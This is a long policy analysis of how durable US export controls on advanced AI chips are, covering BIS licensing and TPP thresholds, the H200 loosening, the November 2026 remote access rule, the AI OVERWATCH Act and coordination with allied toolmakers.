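# How to make controls on AI chips last under political and commercial pressure

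## What AI chip controls are and how often they have changed

AI chip controls, also called compute controls, are government rules that limit who may obtain advanced AI chips or the equipment that makes them, or use such chips remotely. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. The United States has the most far-reaching rules, which mainly target China. It has changed them every year since October 2022, sometimes to close a gap and sometimes to allow chips that an earlier version had blocked. A control is durable to the extent that it keeps its effect when governments, allies or firms want it loosened. By that standard, the American record is mixed. The rules have expanded to cover more products and countries, but individual decisions have often lasted only months.

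### Why governments control chips

AI chips are easier to control than research papers or software because they are physical goods and only a few firms can supply the advanced ones. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the main processors subject to the controls, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The main suppliers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories depend on toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A rule that binds about a dozen companies can therefore cover most of the world's supply.

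The official reason for the controls has mostly been military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the purpose as restricting China's access to technologies that would modernise its armed forces. The law firm Morrison Foerster's memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for any frontier AI model, including civilian ones. By January 2025 the government was also concerned with the large clusters of chips that train the most advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

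Those clusters are also why chip controls could slow the spread of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Training a leading model takes many advanced chips working together for weeks or months. If the first AGI systems need at least as much computing power, a state or firm that cannot assemble such a cluster cannot train one, and a government that limits clusters limits proliferation, meaning the spread of the ability to build a dangerous technology to more states, firms or groups. But nobody knows how much compute AGI will take, and a training method that did the same work with a tenth of the chips would weaken the controls even if the rules stayed the same.

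### Licences, thresholds and official discretion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its main instrument is the export licence, which permits a particular exporter to send a listed item to a particular recipient. How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, applicants can expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application, and under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a problem. A government can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, without removing any product from the control list.

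To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that already counts each multiply-accumulate twice, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length closes a loophole, since a chip that doubles its speed by working on numbers half as long has the same TPP. TPP does not account for memory. The later H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP (National Law Review, 2026),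 which is why BIS sometimes sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

The chips are made in Taiwan, so US jurisdiction would matter much less if it covered only goods made in America. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS used the rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, by extending US controls to any firm in the world that made chips for Huawei with American tools. BIS widened the rule again in 2024, and it then reached South Korean firms operating in China.

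All of this authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS wide discretion. BIS may list items, require licences for them, and take any other lawful step it needs to carry out the Act. It may also act without first publishing a draft rule and hearing comments, as US agencies usually must. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on the H200, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026 and took effect the same day. Congress did not vote on it, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department can block or allow advanced chip exports without any input from Congress. Because officials can impose controls by notice, they or their successors can also lift them by notice.

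### Four years of rules and reversals

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted exports company by company. It put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for all exports to China of the most capable chips and of equipment for making advanced ones. That stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 there. Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which complied with the rule because it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

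BIS closed the gap a year later. Its rules of 17 October 2023, in force from 17 November, introduced TPP and performance density, which is TPP relative to chip size. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too. Nvidia promptly announced more chips for China, including the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

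Up to this point BIS had mainly been tightening controls. Its most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy advanced chips freely. Most other countries could buy up to a fixed amount of computing power, or more through data centres that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and someone who copies them has no need to train anything. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That same month, amid protests from industry and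 allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime the old text remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts they still had to follow.

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence for China, which halted sales. The government promised licences in July and granted them in August, in return for a share of the proceeds. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to use the chip, citing security concerns. BIS also imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software in the spring and withdrew it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. A rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended it about six weeks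 later, for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

The biggest loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. BIS put the decision into regulation with its January 2026 rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

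An exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and that it would ship no more than half as much of the product to China as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is under the ceiling, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is narrowly under it. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is over it. Chinese companies could now apply for chips with the same TPP as the H100, which BIS had first restricted in 2022. But the leading chips had improved since then, with Nvidia's B300 reaching 54,000, so the gap between what Chinese and American companies could buy was still wide.

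The scale of the opening became public only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

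None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that deliveries had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The records are good evidence of what American officials were ready to allow, but poor evidence of what Chinese AI companies received by this route.

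Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend in these changes towards broader controls, "in fits and starts". That is fair for the number of products and countries that the rules cover. It is less true of how powerful a chip a Chinese company may lawfully buy, which probably matters most for AI development. That limit fell, then dropped to zero, and then rose again.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

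While the rules on sales tightened and loosened, Chinese companies could still rent compute through remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network without ever receiving them. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies built data centres across Southeast Asia to meet the demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

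The rule that addresses this took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it is already binding while the agency takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

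Its central provision is a new licence requirement for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer take more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence.

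BIS counts capacity across "linked" data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two sites. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would work better for running finished models than for training a large one, because training needs the chips to exchange data constantly. The company could also rent chips inside the United States. Those chips have never left the country, so the rule as written does not cover them, according to the National Law Review.

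Data centres take on duties that they did not have before, including operators that had no part in importing the chips:

- **Changes of use.** An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese ones needs a licence for the change.
- **Existing contracts.** An operator that already provides "significant" compute to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or face possible export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant".
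- **Customer checks.** Suppliers must get evidence that the data centre has screened its customers for Chinese or other covered ownership, direct or indirect. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.
- **Indirect customers.** A firm elsewhere that trains or supplies models for a user in China counts as well, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

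Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These must name the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The data-centre requirement has no such exemption for American operators. The same document removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, a year and a half after BIS had stopped enforcing it, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

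This is in tension with the H200 policy. In the six months to May 2026, BIS approved chip sales to Chinese companies totalling more than 1,100 times the quantity that now requires a licence to rent to them. The two policies don't formally conflict, because BIS says it will review licence applications case by case, but the same government adopted both within a year. It is also uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for the newer one. BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and the bill has not become law.

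### How a control can be lost

A control can fail even if no one smuggles chips, because officials can repeal it, waive it, decline to enforce it or license exports it would otherwise block. Recent cases involve the Diffusion Rule and the H20 and H200 chips. The proposed remedy is to write controls into statute, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make it harder for a future administration to loosen them. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Controls can also fail if allies set different rules. The Dutch government regulates ASML's exports and the Japanese government regulates Tokyo Electron's, and if either allows sales or repairs that Washington forbids, China can make more chips of its own. The proposed remedy for this is to share controls with the other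 supplier countries.

Both are political failures, in which people with authority over a control stop wanting it or stop applying it. In a technical failure, the authorities still want the control but it stops working. Evasion is the clearest example. Gregory Allen, an analyst who formerly worked at the Defense Department, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, some of them at military research organisations. That is one analyst's figure, and Nvidia maintains that it never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some had ended up there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The proposed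 remedy is hardware verification, which uses functions in the chip or server to report on, or limit, its location and use.

Obsolescence is harder to address. Thresholds go out of date, as the A800 showed within months. Chinese chips can replace American ones, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend processors as behind Nvidia's but increasingly serviceable. Shared limits on chipmaking equipment would slow this substitution. Training may also come to need less compute. A threshold stays current only if it is revised regularly, and revising it requires some of the discretion that a statute would take away.

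The remaining proposal, to change chipmakers' incentives, applies to several of these problems. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limit and has lobbied for permission to sell better ones, because selling to Chinese customers was profitable. A company that earned less from looser rules, or lost more when its chips reached prohibited buyers, would have less reason to lobby for waivers and more reason to check where its chips go.

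## The case for writing the controls into statute

The argument for a statute is that it is harder to undo than an agency rule. BIS wrote the January 2026 rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200, and BIS could withdraw it next week or replace it with a looser one. A ban in an Act of Congress stays in force until Congress passes another Act. Supporters therefore want to write the controls into a law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner", as The Business Times put it.

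Supporters of a statute worry mainly about loosening, because it is harder to reverse than tightening. If BIS tightens a rule by mistake, it can start granting licences again a month later, but chips sold under a mistakenly loosened rule end up in Chinese data centres, and no later rule will bring them back. The quantities are large enough for this to matter. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the main bill, cites Chris McGuire, a former US official. He estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Companies applied to sell slightly more than that, though BIS approved only about a quarter. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), by Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, puts the January rule's cap at the equivalent of nearly 900,000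 H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in December 2025. As introduced, it was mainly a procedure for reviewing licences. The version his committee passed a month later added a flat ban on the most powerful chips. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April 2026, with the same two tiers of licence review and a ban. Both tiers apply only to chips for data centres.

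| Tier | Main thresholds | Examples, with TPP | What BIS must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more; or a lower TPP with high performance density; or memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more | H200 (15,832), MI325X (20,919) | Certify the sale to Congress and wait 30 days |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more; or, for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the covered tier's processing thresholds | B200 (36,000), B300 (54,000) | Refuse every licence |

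BIS's January rule also sets its ceiling at 21,000. For chips already on the market, the bill would therefore write the Trump administration's limit into law rather than restore the stricter controls of 2023. For newer chips, the bill lowers the limit to 4,800, which is meant to prevent more chips like the A800 and H20. If Nvidia released a chip with a TPP of 20,000 in 2027, it would qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule, but the bill would require BIS to refuse it.

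The new line has a gap, however, because the restricted tier has no memory threshold. Khawam thinks the H20 falls below the processing thresholds and that only the covered tier's memory threshold might catch it. A future chip like it, with modest processing power and very fast memory, could therefore avoid the flat ban. Such chips are more useful for running a large model than for training one.

The licence requirement would apply to any company that is located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or whose ultimate parent is there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore count as Chinese. The State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. BIS could not issue general licences, which let many exporters ship without applying individually.

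Before approving a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It would then have to wait 60 days if it sent the application between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. BIS would also have to certify that the sale will not leave American buyers short, erode the US lead over the buyer's country in total computing power, or harm national security. The most demanding certification is that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It is hard to see how an official could sign that for Tencent or Alibaba, given that both are on the Pentagon's list.

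That certification may not have survived. When the bill went into the Senate's defence legislation in July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described a different set of certifications. BIS would certify that a sale does not undermine US supply, divert manufacturing capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. If this summary is complete, BIS would no longer have to vouch for the customer's record, only for compliance with rules BIS itself writes.

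The bill would also cancel all existing licences for covered chips in these countries. BIS would have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The Senate bill sets no deadline for this plan, so an administration could speed up or delay the return of H200 sales by choosing when to submit it.

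One part of the bill loosens the controls. A "trusted United States person", in practice probably a large cloud company, could send chips to most of the world without a licence if it continued to own and control them. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, check its customers and undergo a yearly audit or attestation. It must also keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and investors from countries of concern may own no more than 10% of the company. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle a reason to support a bill that Nvidia opposes.

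### Blocking a licence and lifting a ban

The two tiers would bind a president very differently. Suppose BIS proposes to license 100,000 H200s for a Chinese company. Under the House versions, Congress could stop the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. A president whose own officials proposed the sale would presumably veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The president could therefore go ahead with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

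Under a flat ban, BIS must refuse the licence whatever the White House prefers, so a president who wants to allow the sale needs Congress to pass a new law. Repeal requires 218 votes in the House and a majority in the Senate, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can keep the ban in place. The president could win votes more easily by attaching repeal to a larger bill that Congress has to pass.

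The timetable makes disapproval harder still. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June, would give Congress 30 days to enact a resolution. The Constitution allows a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the president used all ten, both chambers would have to pass the resolution in less than three weeks to leave time to override a veto. The amendment also omits the floor priority that Mast's original bill gave these resolutions in both chambers, so the leaders of either chamber could let the 30 days run out by not scheduling a vote.

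The Senate bill left out the joint resolution. Its two committees would get the documents and 30 days' warning, but Congress could stop a sale only by passing an ordinary law, as it already can. The warning has some value, since Congress did not learn the scale of the H200 approvals until months after BIS granted them. But early notice is much weaker than a ban or the power to block a sale.

### What Congress has done with arms sales

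The House sponsors copied their procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a large arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop the sale. Members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale.

Khawam argues that Congress has most of its influence earlier, in private. The State Department usually informs the committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Staff ask for classified briefings and raise objections, and a senior member of either party can place a "hold" on the sale. A State Department inspector general found in 2020 that the department generally does not issue the formal notice while a hold is in place. If officials change or drop a sale at this stage, no one needs to introduce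 a resolution. The figure of zero therefore understates what Congress has prevented, but it is hard to know by how much because these discussions are confidential.

Committee holds work only while an administration respects them. In 2019 the first Trump administration used an emergency provision to bypass Congress on arms for Saudi Arabia. In February 2025 the second Trump administration ignored a committee hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act would start with a worse relationship between Congress and the administration than the arms law did, because its sponsors wrote it to restrain an administration that had just chosen to sell the chips. Khawam doubts that the informal habits would develop under those conditions. Without them, review of the H200 tier would mostly provide publicity, which might embarrass a president but would not stop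 one determined to sell.

### The route through the defence bill

Mast's committee approved the act on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, even though around a dozen conservative influencers had posted strikingly similar attacks on it in the days before the vote. Two of the posts contained the same typing error. Nobody has established who organised them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill, but the company has not confirmed any connection to the posts.

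A committee vote is only an early step towards a law, so the sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century, which makes it the best available way to pass a measure that the White House has not endorsed. Chip controls had failed by this route the year before, in 2025. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

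In July 2026 the Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 incorporated the AI OVERWATCH Act and two companion measures, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. The draft then stalled for unrelated reasons. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version 219 to 206 eight days later. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

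The politics changed in November, when Mast released the records of the H200 approvals and attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over exports of Nvidia chips. Some reports alleged links between Megaspeed and Chinese intelligence. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the espionage claims unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Huang added to the pressure on 1 December by admitting that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China.

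The controversy probably did more to move party leaders than ordinary members, most of whom had made their positions clear in January. The next step was closed negotiations between the two chambers, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. The Business Times reports that by late November the Republican Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for restrictions and the Senate majority leader called new limits highly probable. The Democrats had also just won both chambers, so Republican leaders could either set the terms in December or leave them to the Democrats the following January. The White House did not endorse the act, but according to Mast it added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

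On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to approve the three measures, according to Eastland's sources, who were familiar with the talks. They told her that the bills had undergone "minimal changes".

As of 4 December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law. The negotiators had not released a final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects Trump to sign because he wants the defence spending and the money for the Iran war. In the same report, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became public, so it is probably too low now.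 If the package fails before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

### How long the ban would last

Accounts differ on how long the ban on the top tier would last, partly because the text changed. The U.S. Senate's April bill gives no end date. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks said the measure would extend the president's existing policy "for 18 months". *Tech* (2026), a news report that the senator's office reposted, said the new version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. In December Eastland wrote that the ban would last "at least 18 months".

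The "two years" probably refers to a clause on thresholds. Under the April bill, BIS could not change the definition of a restricted chip until 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. After that, it could change the thresholds if it judged that national security would not suffer, consulted Congress for 30 days and won a majority on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where all the votes belong to agencies that answer to the president. The ban would have stayed in the law, but officials could have raised the threshold from 21,000 to, say, 60,000 and begun licensing chips that had been off limits.

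The final text may contain a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, or it may only have shortened the period before BIS can change the thresholds. The result would be similar. If the 18 months run from a signing in late December 2026, they end in June 2028, about seven months before President Trump leaves office. He already says that China should not have Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. So the ban would bind an administration that mostly agrees with it and lapse before the next one takes office.

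An 18-month ban would still be useful to its supporters. President Trump has reversed himself on chips before, and the law would make it much harder to offer Blackwells in a trade negotiation in 2027. But the general argument for codifying a control is that it should outlast the people who favoured it, and an 18-month ban would not do that. Supporters would have to assemble the votes again once it ended.

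### The satellite precedent

Congress has taken this kind of decision away from presidents before. In 1990 it suspended exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, but let the president waive the ban in the national interest, which George H. W. Bush and Clinton did repeatedly. In 1996 Clinton moved most commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more permissive system. Reports then emerged that American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites back on the munitions list in the defence bill for fiscal 1999.

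This time the control lasted. Satellites stayed on the munitions list for the rest of Clinton's presidency, all of George W. Bush's and most of Obama's first term, until the defence bill for fiscal 2013 let the president move them again. Many went back to Commerce in 2014. Even then Congress kept a statutory ban on sending satellites to China, which the president could waive case by case.

The law also had a drawback. It covered exports to allies as well as to China, and European manufacturers began to advertise satellites that customers could launch on Chinese rockets because they contained no American parts. The American industry blamed the rules for lost orders and spent years lobbying against them. Congress eventually allowed looser rules for sales to friendly countries, where the controls burdened the industry most and helped security least.

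The satellite case closely parallels that of chips. In both, a president relaxed a control on technology for China, controversy followed, and members of Congress turned to the defence bill to restrain him, though Congress has not yet passed the bill that covers chips. The satellite law lasted about fourteen years under three presidents, while the 1990 ban, which allowed waivers, was waived almost at once. The flat ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act applies only to adversaries and has no waiver in its April version, so it resembles the part of the satellite regime that survived. Still, this is only one case, and the commercial pressure on chips is likely to be greater. Khawam estimates that the ban would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia and AMD.

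### Rigidity, enforcement and presidential discretion

Writing the controls into statute makes them harder to correct as well as harder to loosen. Congress would be fixing numbers in law even though the leading chip's TPP rose from about 16,000 to 54,000 in a few years. Khawam warns that inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone. He would prefer to put the best chips under notification and review too, with no emergency waiver. He argues that the arms law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets out a process and leaves the outcome open.

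The arms law's procedure has lasted, but it has not stopped any sale that Congress formally tried to block. A similar procedure would do little to keep particular chips out of China, because a president could complete it in 30 days with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto.

Outdated thresholds would also be a danger mostly where they were too strict. The bill would add a section to ECRA and leave BIS's other powers alone, so BIS could still restrict chips that the statute missed, including those with low processing power and high memory. But BIS could not relax the limits for a time. That would matter if they came to cover ordinary products, and a TPP of 4,800 may look very modest by 2030. The exclusion of chips not designed or marketed for data centres reduces this risk. Falling compute needs are a harder problem, because as they weakened the statutory limits, Congress would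 have to pass a new law or rely on BIS to fill the gap.

A president may also leave a statute unenforced. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and renewed the order several times while he looked for a buyer. Chip exporters would take a bigger risk by relying on such an order, because shipping without a valid licence is an offence that the next administration could prosecute. Quieter neglect is more likely. BIS could open few investigations, or narrowly interpret the clause that covers products "functionally equivalent" to a listed chip. The bill does little to prevent either, and nothing to stop smugglers, who never apply for a licence.

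The White House objects that Congress would be taking over the president's job. David Sacks, then the administration's adviser on AI, shared a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority and commented, "Correct." The objection is legally weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls chip exports only because Congress delegated that power in ECRA. Congress has banned exports directly before, including arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism.

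The practical version of the objection, that a statute would weaken the president's bargaining position, is stronger. BIS lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in 2025 as part of a bargain over rare earth magnets. If the law forbade licensing Blackwells, a president could not offer them in the next such bargain. The bill's supporters see that as an advantage, because they do not think these chips should be for sale at any price. Whether they are right depends on how much the chips would help China build more capable AI, and how soon. Unlike a tariff cut, a chip sale cannot be reversed after delivery. It seems reasonable to give up some bargaining power over the few products that would matter most for training an AGI, but much less reasonable to do so for the whole control list.

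### Remote access and doubtful legal authority

A statute on remote access might give BIS a power it does not clearly have, rather than only making an existing rule last. ECRA lets BIS control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Someone in Shanghai who rents time on a cluster in Malaysia receives no item, which is why BIS used to advise that such rentals fell outside its rules.

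The remote access rule of November 2026 avoids the problem by regulating the chips and their owners. Part of the rule has a fairly firm legal basis. BIS has long required licences for exports that the seller knows are going to a prohibited use, and it can treat service to Chinese AI companies as such a use. The duties on data centres that already have their chips are harder to justify, because nobody sells or moves the hardware when, for example, a Malaysian operator replaces a local customer with a Chinese one.

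The government can answer that, under its regulations, a change in the end use or end user of an item within one country counts as a transfer. A challenger would reply, citing BIS's old advice, that the operator still owns and runs the chips, so the customer is buying a service and is not their user. The challenger could also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that BIS backed to fill this gap. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under ECRA, and a judge might well ask why the agency wanted a power that it now claims to have had all along. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency's reading.

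A lawsuit would still be difficult to win. ECRA exempts BIS from the law that companies usually use to sue federal agencies, so a data-centre operator would have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or raise the point in its defence after BIS had penalised it. Courts are also cautious in national security cases. But even if nobody sues, the doubt may lead some foreign operators to risk ignoring the February deadline for licensing existing contracts. A later administration that disliked the rule could also cite the doubt as a reason to drop it.

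The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act mentioned remote access only among the security standards for trusted American companies. Eastland reports that the defence bill goes further, with provisions, supported by Republican Senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If these provisions become law, they should settle most of the argument about authority from then on, though penalties for earlier conduct would still depend on ECRA as it stands.

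Whether a law would make the control last depends on its wording. If the law only permits BIS to restrict remote access, as the Remote Access Security Act would, it would protect the November rule in court, but BIS could still repeal the rule at any time. If the law orders BIS to restrict remote access, an administration that wanted to let Chinese companies rent large clusters again would need Congress to change the law.

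## The case for shared controls with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

A ban in American law binds American officials but not the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean governments, whose companies make many of the machines and parts that China would need to produce its own AI chips. Supporters of shared controls argue that they close gaps in supply, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy a tool from an American company may be able to buy a similar one in Japan. They also argue that shared controls last longer, because a government faces greater consequences for breaking a joint commitment than for changing its own rule. Good evidence shows that uncoordinated controls leave gaps in supply. The claim that shared controls last longer is less certain, because a partner that restricted its companies at Washington's request may see little reason to continue once Washington has abandoned its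 own controls.

### What each country supplies

The Netherlands matters because of ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and it has never shipped one to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute is now about older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially the immersion type, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer patterns than these machines normally allow by splitting each pattern into several exposures. This is slower and spoils more chips, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used it in 2023 to make an advanced phone processor for Huawei.

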